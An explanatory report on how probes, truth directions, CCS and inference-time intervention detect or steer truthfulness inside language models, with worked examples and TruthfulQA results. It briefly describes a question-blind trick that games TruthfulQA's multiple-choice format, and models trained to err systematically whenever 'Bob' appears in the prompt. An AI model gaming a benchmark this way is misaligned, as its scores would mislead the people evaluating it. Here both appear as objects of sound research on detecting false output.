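# Truth directions, hidden-state probes and TruthX compared with attention-based detection of false output in language models

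## What inside a language model can show whether it is telling the truth?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. Nothing in this process checks the output against facts, and models sometimes write fluent but false sentences, which researchers call hallucinations. Some methods for catching them use only the text, either by looking up the claim or by sampling several answers to the same question to see whether they agree.

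Another approach uses the numbers the network computes while producing each token. Some researchers use hidden states, the vectors that represent each token inside the network, and others use attention weights, which record how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Both methods require access to the network's internals, so most experiments use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These models mostly have between 2 and 70 billion parameters and are much weaker than the best systems of late 2026.

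### One token's path through the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers with the same design. To process the token "is" in "The capital of France is", the network first converts it into a list of numbers. That list has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B, one of four open models that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi probed in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026). The list is the initial value of the token's residual stream, a vector to which every later module adds its output. The value of this vector at any layer is called a hidden state.

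Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with an attention module and a feed-forward module. The attention module brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward module transforms each token's vector separately, and many researchers think the model stores facts there. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

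The attention module contains many heads that run in parallel. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a head's work as reading from the residual streams of the current and earlier tokens, gathering information from some of them and writing the result to the current stream. The head computes an attention weight *a* for each of those tokens, and the weights sum to one. It also computes a value vector *v* from each token. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) gives the formula for the head's output in matrix form. For a single token it comes to a weighted sum:

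head output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

An attention head at the word "is" might put 0.7 of its weight on "France" and spread the other 0.3 over the remaining words. If "Italy" replaces "France", the weights may stay the same, but the head's output changes because "Italy" has a different value vector. The weights show where the information came from. Because the output carries the information itself, it is a hidden state, even though an attention head produces it.

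The two best-known methods for making models more truthful both belong to the hidden-state family. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, add a vector to the outputs of selected attention heads. Zhang, Yu and Feng (2024), in *TruthX*, edit the outputs of whole attention and feed-forward modules. Zhang and colleagues describe the earlier method as an edit to "attention patterns". This wording is loose because Li and colleagues' equation adds the vector after the head has mixed information from other tokens, so the head's attention weights at that step stay the same.

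### Probes, steering and AUROC

A linear probe is a classifier that scores a hidden state by a weighted sum of its entries. If a hidden state had only three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe's weights were (0.8, 0.4, −1), the score would be 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.7. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns this score into a probability of 0.67 that the statement is true.

To find the weights, researchers run labelled true and false statements through the model, save a hidden state for each and fit the weights that best separate the two groups. They usually take the hidden state at the last token, because only that position has had access to the whole statement. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average hidden state first, and they call the resulting weight vector the truth direction of that layer. (Other ways of finding a direction exist, and they can give different vectors.)

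Steering means adding a vector to hidden states while the model runs, to change what it writes. If we add the probe's own weights to the hidden state above, we get (2.8, −0.6, −0.5). The probe's score rises from 0.7 to 2.5 and its probability from 0.67 to 0.92. We would need an experiment to find out whether the model's next words become more truthful, since later layers may not use the pattern that the probe picked up.

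The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If a probe gives three true statements the scores 1.2, 0.7 and −0.1, and two false ones 0.3 and −0.5, the true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector reaches 1.

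AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If we add 10 to all five scores, AUROC stays at 0.83, but a user who calls everything above zero "true" will now accept both false statements. So a detector can rank statements very well and still give useless true-or-false labels because its cutoff is in the wrong place.

### Three targets under one name

Papers on "truthfulness" measure at least three different things. One is whether a statement that the model reads is true. Poulis and colleagues study this with sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." They distinguish it from research on whether an answer that the model writes is correct. The two look alike because a model also processes its own output token by token. But a probe that separates true from false sentences in a tidy dataset may do worse on the model's own mistakes, because the model assigned those sentences a high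 enough probability to write them.

The third target is whether a document supplied by the user supports the text. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) follows earlier surveys in separating factuality errors from faithfulness errors. In one of its examples, plastic pollution harms marine life and disrupts ocean ecosystems, according to the supplied passage. The model's answer to a question about the harms is that plastic pollution disrupts recycling efforts in cities. This may well be true, but nothing in the passage supports it. A summary can also repeat a document's mistake faithfully and so be false about the world. In this report, "factual error" means output that is false about the world, and "contextual hallucination" means output that the supplied document does not support.

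Attention weights are clearly relevant to contextual hallucination because they show how much the new text draws on the document. They are less directly relevant to factual errors, because a model answering from memory has no document to attend to.

### TruthfulQA and its scores

Inference-time intervention and TruthX take their training examples and their main test from the same benchmark, *TruthfulQA*. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 short questions, which cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. The questions are meant to elicit what they call imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model learns because people often write them. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues selected 437 of the questions adversarially,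 by trying candidates on that same model and discarding those it consistently got right. They then wrote another 380 without testing them.

The benchmark has two forms. In the first, the model writes an answer, and judges score it in two ways:

- **True** is the percentage of answers that avoid asserting anything false. The standard is literal truth about the real world, so a claim that holds only within astrology counts as false.
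- **Info** is the percentage of answers that give information bearing on the question.

"I have no comment" asserts nothing false, so it counts as true. A model that gave this reply to all 817 questions would score 100% on True and 0% on Info. Researchers therefore report the product, True*Info, which would be zero for this model. Lin and colleagues used human judges for their main results. Later papers mostly use two versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned to imitate human judgements.

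For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model that TruthX starts from, Zhang and colleagues report 36.96% True and 86.29% Info. They multiply these to get a True*Info of 31.90%, which can differ from the share of answers that are both true and informative. That share could be anywhere between 23% and 37%. Lin and colleagues counted it directly for their human participant, who gave true answers 94% of the time and answers both true and informative 87% of the time. For the best model of 2021, the figures were 58% and 21%.

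In the second form, researchers compute the probability that the model assigns to each of several ready-made answers, instead of having it write its own. MC1 is the percentage of questions on which the model assigns the highest probability to the one correct answer. *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* explains that each correct answer is listed with four or five wrong ones, so blind guessing would score a little under 20%. Llama-2-7B-Chat scores 34.64%.

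MC1 has a known defect. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reports that a simple decision tree can reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the question at all. Many of the wrong options are paraphrases of each other, so the odd one out is often correct. The makers responded with a version that offers only two options. They also found that nearly all models scored better on two options than on the longer list, which suggests that models had not been exploiting the trick much. The trick works best when a model sees all the options together, and the original method scores each one separately. I would still worry more about probes than about test-takers here, 

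because a probe trained on these answer lists could pick up the same regularities of wording.

The benchmark is also old. In 2021 the largest models were generally the least truthful on it, but by the time the two-option version appeared, the most capable models often scored highest. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level on that version.

### The gap between what a model encodes and what it writes

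Looking inside a language model is useful because the model sometimes writes a wrong answer that a probe of its hidden states can identify as wrong. The best-known early figure comes from Li and colleagues, who ran 5,918 TruthfulQA question–answer pairs through LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model from Meta with about 7 billion parameters, and trained one probe on the output of each attention head. Many probes did no better than chance (50%), but the best one classified 83.3% of the held-out pairs correctly. Li and colleagues put the gap between probe accuracy and the model's accuracy when writing its own answers at about 40 percentage points.

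That figure is now out of date, and it compares two different tasks. The probe classifies answers written by someone else as right or wrong, and random guessing would be correct half the time, whereas the model has to write its own answers to questions chosen because models get them wrong. Some gap would therefore appear even if the hidden states contained no information missing from the output.

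In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison by using the probe and the output probabilities to score the same candidate answers. For each question, they paired every correct candidate with every incorrect one and measured the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 factual questions, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. The probe beat the best output-based score for every model and every type of question. Its average relative advantage was 40%, which is unrelated to the 40 points for LLaMA-7B, and ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

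Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never answered "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. They also showed the model each candidate answer and used the probability of the word "True" as its score. These scores ranked five of the eight pairs correctly, while the probe ranked all eight correctly. Across the three models, though, using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, a much smaller gain than such cases suggest.

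The gap also appears in larger models. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tests eight models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 80 questions in which the evidence in the prompt contradicts common sense, such as a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. An answer counts as right if that evidence supports it. In every model, a linear readout of the hidden state was right at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time. The result is about reasoning from supplied evidence, not about stored facts.

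Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that most of this detection does not require access to hidden states. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether a conclusion followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on its hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.964, but the difference between the model's logits for YES and NO, which requires no training, reached 0.887. That difference was positive on every problem, which is why the model always answered YES, but it tended to be larger when the conclusion did follow. Moving the cutoff from zero to a single fitted value raised accuracy to 81%. The probe's AUROC advantage over the logits was 0.076 for this model and only 0.008 for the version with 8 billion parameters.

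This does not rule out Gekhman and colleagues' result, because they also compared their probe with output probabilities, and the probe did better. The two studies used different tasks. Villuri and colleagues' problems contain everything needed to solve them, while questions about bus manufacturers depend on what the model can recall. Both sets of results would fit if the gap between probes and output probabilities is real for recalled facts but is only a cutoff error in many yes-or-no tasks. A high probe score means little until someone has compared it with the model's own output probabilities, and sometimes with simpler measures. When Villuri and colleagues had models write out conclusions in full, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the hidden-state probes.

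## How is a truth direction found, and does the model use it?

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, provided some of the early evidence that hidden states separate true from false statements. They trained a small neural network, SAPLMA, to read one hidden state and output the probability that the sentence is true. SAPLMA does not look for a direction, but other methods use a single vector instead of a network, which is easier to interpret and which researchers can test by steering.

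### SAPLMA

Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five, they started from a table of facts and made false sentences by taking a value from another row, so "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They ran the sentences through two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7b, and saved the hidden state of the final word at five layers, from the middle of the network to the end. They trained a classifier with three hidden layers, of 256, 128 and 64 units, on the hidden states from five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about the test topic.

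SAPLMA's average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama-2-7b, where 50% is chance. Llama's results ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. The same classifier reached only 54% on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, which suggests that the wording of the sentences reveals little about whether they are true. SAPLMA's scores also reflect more than how probable a sentence is. OPT-6.7b gives "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", partly because the first sentence is shorter and more common. SAPLMA scored the first sentence 0.03 and the second 0.62.

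SAPLMA was less accurate on sentences the model had generated itself, reaching at most 64% on 245 sentences from OPT-6.7b. It classified about 70% of them as true, when only about half were. Part of the error came from a cutoff that was too low. Azaria and Mitchell fitted a new cutoff on 30% of the sentences, which raised it from 0.5 to about 0.88, and accuracy on the rest reached 71%. GPT-4, when asked directly, labelled 84% of the same 245 sentences correctly.

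SAPLMA's classifier has three hidden layers, so it can use patterns that no single direction captures. SAPLMA therefore shows that the hidden states contain information about truth, but not that this information lies along one direction.

### Contrast-consistent search

SAPLMA needs someone to label its training sentences. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to avoid labels because people may not be able to check everything that future models write. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". For "Are cats mammals?", one text must be true and the other false, and CCS does not require a label showing which is true.

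The two texts also differ in a way that has nothing to do with truth, since one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues average the hidden states of all the "Yes" texts and subtract the result from each of them, then do the same for the "No" texts. They then fit a linear probe that converts a hidden state into a probability *p* that the text is true. The fitting minimises this loss, averaged over all pairs:

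loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve this by assigning 0.5 to every answer, so the second term, the confidence loss, is smaller when the lower probability is closer to zero. If the probe assigns 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total loss of 0.05. Assigning 0.5 to both would give a total loss of 0.25.

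The CCS loss is zero for a probe that gives 1 to every true text and 0 to every false one, but it is also zero for a probe that does the reverse. CCS can therefore sort answers into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both ways of labeling the groups on the test set and reported the better score, so their evaluation used labels and no probe could score below 50%.

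Burns and colleagues tested six models that predate ChatGPT, among them T5 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, on ten datasets ranging from film reviews to common-sense questions. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. These averages exclude one model, T0, which had been trained on most of the datasets. Burns and colleagues also tried starting the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on its hidden states went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The results were much the same when the earlier answers were correct, so the drop may be due to the unfamiliar prompt format rather than to the model giving answers that its hidden states represent as false.

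*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that the CCS loss function does not pick out truth in particular. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe could give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when the property holds, and the reverse when it does not. This probe is perfectly consistent and confident, so its loss is zero, even though its output does not depend on which answer is correct. The proof shows only that such probes exist, and a linear probe may be unable to express many of them, but the paper also reports experiments in which CCS found features other than knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that this happens because any feature that differs strongly between the two halves of each pair will have a low loss, and the probe tends to settle on the most prominent one.

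In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested the full CCS loss and each of its two terms separately on Llama-2-7b. On statements about cities, the full loss gave 99% accuracy, the confidence term alone gave 98%, and the consistency term alone gave 70%. The confidence term rules out the solution of answering 0.5 to everything, but ruling it out in other ways did not make up for removing the term. They conclude that the term's main effect is to pull the probe towards directions along which the hidden states vary a lot. In a set of matched pairs, truth is often one of these directions. When it is not, CCS can fail, as it did on RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, where it scored 54%.

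So the accuracy seems to come mostly from the contrast pairs. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) reached the same conclusion after finding several other loss functions with high accuracy. Contrast pairs are also useful when labels are available. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Logistic regression on contrast pairs was the best way to recover the correct answers from these models' hidden states.

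### Logistic regression and the mass-mean direction

When labels are available, the standard way to fit a linear probe is logistic regression, which chooses the weights that give the correct labels the highest probability. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argue that the resulting vector can be a poor guide to how the model represents truth. They propose a simpler alternative, the mass-mean direction, which is the average hidden state of the true statements minus the average hidden state of the false statements.

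A two-dimensional example shows how the two can differ. Suppose the average false statement is at (−1, 0) and the average true one at (1, 0), so truth affects only the first entry. A second feature, perhaps the topic of the sentence, lies along (1, 1) and varies independently of truth. With a little random noise added, the covariance matrix within each class is [[1.25, 1], [1, 1.25]], so each entry has a variance of 1.25 and the two entries tend to rise and fall together.

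The mass-mean direction is (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0), so a probe that uses it depends only on the first entry. Each average is 1 away from the cutoff at zero, and the standard deviation is √1.25, or about 1.12. If both classes follow a normal distribution, the probe classifies about 81% of statements correctly.

The second entry can improve the score. Its average is the same for true and false statements, but it indicates how much of the first entry is due to topic. Multiplying the mass-mean direction by the inverse of the covariance matrix gives a vector proportional to (1, −0.8), so the new score is the first entry minus 0.8 times the second. Its averages are still −1 and 1, but its variance falls from 1.25 to 0.45, which raises accuracy to about 93%.

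For steering, the ranking of the two directions reverses. Adding (2, 0) to the average false statement gives exactly the average true statement. No multiple of (1, −0.8) can do this, because every step along that direction also changes the second entry. Adding (1.22, −0.98) moves the average false statement to (0.22, −0.98), which the corrected probe scores the same as the average true statement. But if later layers use the first entry to determine truth, this step makes only 61% of the intended change and also causes an unintended change of topic.

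Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data, logistic regression finds this corrected direction when both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. Schouten and Bloem describe the same split geometrically, with one vector perpendicular to the boundary between true and false and another running from a false statement to its true counterpart. The two vectors coincide only if no other feature interferes, so the best vector for classifying can differ from the best one for steering, even when both come from the same data. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) applies the distinction to reasoning problems. Its probes predicted whether a model's final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94, but it used other methods to build further directions for steering.

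The mass-mean direction has its own weakness, because it includes everything that differs on average between the true and false examples. If the true sentences in a dataset are also more common in ordinary text than the false ones, the direction will partly measure how common a sentence is.

### Which layer and which token?

A direction belongs to one layer, and the choice of layer affects what it measures. SAPLMA did best at layer 20 of 32 in OPT-6.7b and at layer 16 in Llama-2-7b. Burns and colleagues mostly used the last layer for simplicity, but the middle layers worked better in two of their models.

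Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the best layer depends on the task. For simple facts about cities, probes were almost perfect from the early or middle layers. For arithmetic, and for statements that required counting how many of five cities are in Germany, probes could detect truth only from much later layers. When the list had only two cities, the model could check each one separately instead of counting, and probes could detect truth as early as for simple facts.

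High accuracy at an early layer can be misleading. Probes for simple city statements were nearly perfect from layer 4, but the early-layer probes failed on sentences containing "not", which suggests that they had learned a surface feature. Some researchers choose the layer at which the gap between true and false statements is largest relative to the spread within each group. Poulis and colleagues computed this ratio for all their tasks and found that the layer where it peaked varied by task.

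Marks and Tegmark chose the layer and token by patching, which replaces one hidden state with its counterpart from another run. Their prompt gives two statements about cities, one labelled TRUE and the other FALSE, then the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and the words "This statement is:". A second prompt has "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They ran the Toronto prompt and saved all its hidden states. They then ran the Chicago prompt many times, each time swapping in one saved hidden state and measuring how far the model's answer shifted from FALSE towards TRUE.

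In LLaMA-2-13B, three groups of hidden states made a difference. The first, at the name of the city, probably encodes which city it is. The second is at the end of the prompt, where the model has already computed its answer. The third is at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark concluded that this third group might encode whether the whole statement is true, and they used the hidden state at the full stop in layer 15, the latest layer in the group. They chose the full stop over the last word because the last word's hidden states sometimes cluster by the word itself, with all the sentences about China together. LLaMA-2-70B was less consistent, gathering information at the full stop for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish words.

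### Do directions carry over to other statements?

Marks and Tegmark wanted to know whether a model has one representation of truth or a separate one for each topic. They built simple datasets with a fixed template each:

- **Cities:** "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine."
- **Translations:** "The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'."
- **Comparisons:** "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and the same with "smaller".
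- **Compound statements:** versions of the city and translation sentences with "not", and pairs of city sentences joined by "and" or "or".

To remove shortcuts, they made false sentences name each country about as often as true ones do, so a probe cannot learn that sentences ending in "China" are usually false. They also used three messier datasets from earlier research, with claims such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable".

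In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, true and false statements within each simple dataset separated clearly along the two directions in which the hidden states varied most. The direction from false to true sometimes differed between datasets. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in the same direction in the 70B model but in opposite directions in the 13B model, where a probe trained on one set would label true statements in the other as false and false ones as true. In the 7B model, statements grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

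Transfer between datasets also improved with model size. In the 13B and 70B models, logistic regression, the mass-mean direction and CCS all classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly after training only on number comparisons, with both "larger" and "smaller". In the 7B model, the mass-mean direction did worse than the other two. Training on statements together with their opposites helped, probably because features that correlate with truth in one half of the data correlate with falsehood in the other half and cancel out.

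A probe might also succeed by detecting probable text. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text, using 10,000 texts that state no facts. Each text ends with either the token that LLaMA-13B ranked most likely or the one it ranked 100th. These probes did well on the Spanish translations, where a statement's truth has a correlation of 0.95 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives it. For negated translations the correlation is −0.89, because after openings such as "The city of Paris is not in" the model gives a high probability to the familiar word, which makes the sentence false. On datasets with negative correlations like this, the likely-text probes did worse than chance. The truth probes must therefore have learned something besides probability.

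### Does changing the direction change the answer?

Even a probe that transfers well may detect information the model never uses. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point for networks built from ReLU units, a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero. If such a network treats two groups of inputs differently, the groups must be linearly separable at some layer. But a later layer can map separable groups to the same output, so separability alone doesn't show that the network treats them differently.

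Marks and Tegmark tested directly whether the model uses a truth direction. They gave the model two labelled statements about Spanish words and a third to label. They then shifted the hidden states at the end of the third statement, adding a truth direction if the statement was false and subtracting it if it was true. As in the two-dimensional example, they scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement would make that direction's own probe score it the same as the average true statement.

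The reported measure is the normalised indirect effect. For false statements, it is the change in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) that the shift causes, divided by the original gap between true and false statements. Suppose this difference averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.4 for true ones, a gap of 1.0. If the shift raises the average for false statements to 0.17, the effect is 0.77. An effect of 0 means the shift changed nothing, and 1 means the model now labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones.

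| Training data | Method | 13B, false→true | 13B, true→false | 70B, false→true | 70B, true→false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | .13 | .19 | .55 | .99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | .77 | .90 | .58 | .89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | .33 | .52 | .61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | .31 | .73 | .55 | .96 |
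| Larger than | Logistic regression | .28 | .27 | .61 | .96 |
| Larger than | Mass-mean | .71 | .79 | .67 | 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | .07 | .13 | .54 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller than | Mass-mean | .26 | .53 | .66 | 1.03 |
| Larger and smaller than | CCS | .08 | .17 | .57 | 1.02 |
| Likely text | Logistic regression | .05 | .08 | .18 | .46 |
| Likely text | Mass-mean | .70 | .54 | .68 | .27 |

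In LLaMA-2-13B, the two methods differ most when the directions are trained on cities. Logistic regression scores .13 and .19, and mass-mean scores .77 and .90, even though the two classify the Spanish statements about equally well. We would expect a gap from the two-dimensional example, though this one is much wider. In the 70B model, most of mass-mean's advantage disappears, and logistic regression trained on cities scores higher for turning true statements false, at .99 compared with .89. Across the directions trained on true and false statements, mass-mean scores higher in 14 of 16 comparisons, but nearly all of its large leads are in the smaller model.

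Two results remain unexplained. First, adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones made the probes more accurate on Spanish translations but reduced the mass-mean effect in the 13B model from .71 and .79 to .26 and .53. Second, the mass-mean direction from likely and unlikely text (last row) scores .70 and .54 in the 13B model, although it classifies truth poorly and its training texts state no facts.

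Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and probability are strongly correlated on the Spanish statements. If so, probability could also account for part of the other directions' effect, since this test cannot separate it from truth. Running the same test on negated statements, where the correlation is reversed, would help to separate the two. Probability is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because truth directions steer better than the likely-text direction in most cases.

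This experiment also uses an easy task, in which the model only has to choose between the words TRUE and FALSE for a given statement. Results are less consistent when a model has to produce the answer itself. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted a correctness direction for Qwen2-7B on 200 questions and steered the model on another 617. Going from the strongest negative push to the strongest positive one changed the results by 9.1 percentage points, while random and perpendicular directions changed them by less than one. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also found effects in Llama-8B, but they were mostly helpful for directions specific to one domain and harmful for the general direction.

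In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), however, pushing the models' hidden states along a correctness direction did almost nothing useful. The few changes in answers occurred whether the push was positive or negative, mostly on the same handful of borderline questions. A direction for refusing to answer did control the models' behaviour. The paper's explanation is that a model can always begin a refusal, but a correct answer requires a particular fact, which one direction cannot supply. This would also help explain why Marks and Tegmark's effects are so large, since the model could always produce either of the two words they needed.

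Other experiments remove a direction instead of adding one. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used Minerva-7B and 25 prompts on which the model gave a false answer instead of the correct one. A linear probe could tell true from false premises with 77% accuracy, but deleting its direction from the hidden states restored the correct answer in none of the 25 cases. Deleting a direction tied to the false word restored the correct answer in 11. The probe had found real information about whether a premise was true, but apparently not what kept the model giving the false answer.

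However, a failed intervention is weaker evidence than it may seem. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studied simpler tasks, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. Removing the probe's direction harmed performance more than removing any of 200 control directions, but did not erase the information from the hidden states. A model might therefore still use information about truth after an experimenter removes one direction that carries it. The size of the intervention also matters. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a direction that recovers a true-or-false label perfectly but has no effect when added in small amounts. In one condition, the model never answered truthfully before the intervention, so the test could only have detected an improvement.

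### Why would a truth direction form?

Azaria and Mitchell suggest that a model tracks whether a statement is true because this helps it predict the next token. For example, text that follows "The sun orbits the Earth" is fairly likely to describe this as an old misconception, whereas text that follows "The Earth orbits the sun" might move on to other planets.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. They expect a false statement to be followed by another, while Azaria and Mitchell expect a correction, but in both cases a model will predict the text better if it tracks whether what came before is true.

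As evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues counted labelled events in 2,913 news articles. About 2% of the events were labelled "certainly false", and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. This is only weak support for the hypothesis, because the labels record whether an event happened according to the article. An accurate report that a strike did not take place would therefore count as false.

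The main argument comes from an artificial language. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ both attributes in an example are correct, and otherwise both are random. If the first attribute is wrong, the model should therefore be much less confident about the second. With a very large number of possible attributes, the benefit of knowing whether an example is true is

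H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits per prediction of the second attribute. This is 1 bit when half the examples are true and only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. A truth direction would thus help even in mostly accurate text, but the pressure to form one would be small.

Ravfogel and colleagues then analyse a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward module. The head averages information from the subject and the attribute. Training makes their contributions opposite, so they largely cancel when the attribute is correct. A wrong attribute leaves a remainder, which makes the hidden state of a false example longer than that of a true one.

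A linear probe cannot detect the extra length directly, because the extra piece points in a different direction for each wrong pair. The next step, layer normalisation, rescales every vector to the same length. Suppose that every hidden state contains a fixed component of size 1, and that false examples also have an extra piece of size √3 at right angles to it, which gives them a total length of 2. After every vector is rescaled to length 1, the fixed component is still 1 in true examples but only 0.5 in false ones, so a linear probe with a cutoff of 0.75 separates them perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation no linear probe could separate the two groups at the token for the first attribute. The rescaling also enlarges the scores in true examples, which makes the model more confident when it predicts the second attribute.

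When the researchers trained all the parts of such a model, with 512 subjects and 99% true examples, it learned in two phases. It memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 batches. The truth direction appeared quite suddenly after about 7,500 batches, and at about the same time the model became less confident about the second attribute in false examples. With 99.9% true examples the direction took longer to form, and with 100% it did not form. Small transformers with feed-forward modules went through the same two phases when trained on English sentences that the researchers had paired by truth value.

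They also looked for signs of this in ordinary pretrained models. In Llama-3-8B, the correct word was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the mass-mean direction at layer 11, multiplied by three, tended to make the correct word more likely, even after false sentences. This suggests that the model tracks whether the preceding text is true and uses such a direction when choosing its next word.

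The mechanism has less support. Ravfogel and colleagues examined versions of Pythia-6.9B saved at different stages of training. Between steps 1,000 and 143,000, the share of facts the model could complete rose from under 1% to 87.5%, and the AUROC of a probe for whether the preceding text was true rose from 0.47 to 0.83. But the two rose together for much of training, rather than one after the other. The truth signal also built up gradually over many layers, and the researchers found no evidence that layer normalisation created it. They present their mechanism as one possible route to a truth direction and expect large models may use others.

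## How does inference-time intervention push a model toward truthful answers?

Inference-time intervention uses truth directions to change what a model writes. Li and colleagues tested it in 2023 on three models with about 7 billion parameters each: LLaMA-7B, and Alpaca and Vicuna, which other groups had made by training LLaMA-7B to follow instructions. All three are long obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest, but researchers still use the method as a baseline.

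### From labelled answers to a shift

The method starts with one probe for each of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 attention heads (32 layers of 32 heads). Li and colleagues trained each probe on the head's output at the last token, using four fifths of 5,918 question–answer pairs from TruthfulQA, and measured its accuracy on the rest.

The most accurate single-head probe, on the 18th head of the 14th layer, reached 83.3%. A probe on the outputs of all the heads together reached 84.4%, so the 128 numbers from that one head were almost as useful as all 131,072.

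Li and colleagues then ranked the heads by probe accuracy and kept the top K. They settled on K = 48, less than 5% of the heads. For each selected head, they computed the mass-mean direction and scaled it to length one. As the model generated each new token, they added a multiple of this direction to the head's output.

In one layer, the attention module's update becomes:

x′ = x + Σₕ Qₕ [Attₕ(Pₕx) + ασₕθₕ]

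- **x** is the token's residual stream before the attention module, and **x′** is the residual stream after it.
- **Σₕ** means a sum over all the heads *h* in the layer.
- **Pₕ** is a matrix that converts the residual stream from 4,096 numbers to the 128 that head *h* works with, and **Qₕ** converts the result back.
- **Attₕ** is the step in which the head mixes in information from earlier tokens. Its result is the head output.
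- **θₕ** is the truth direction for head *h*. It is zero for heads outside the top K.
- **σₕ** is the standard deviation of that head's outputs along θₕ, measured over the true and false examples together.
- **α** is the strength of the intervention, which the user chooses. It is the same for all heads.

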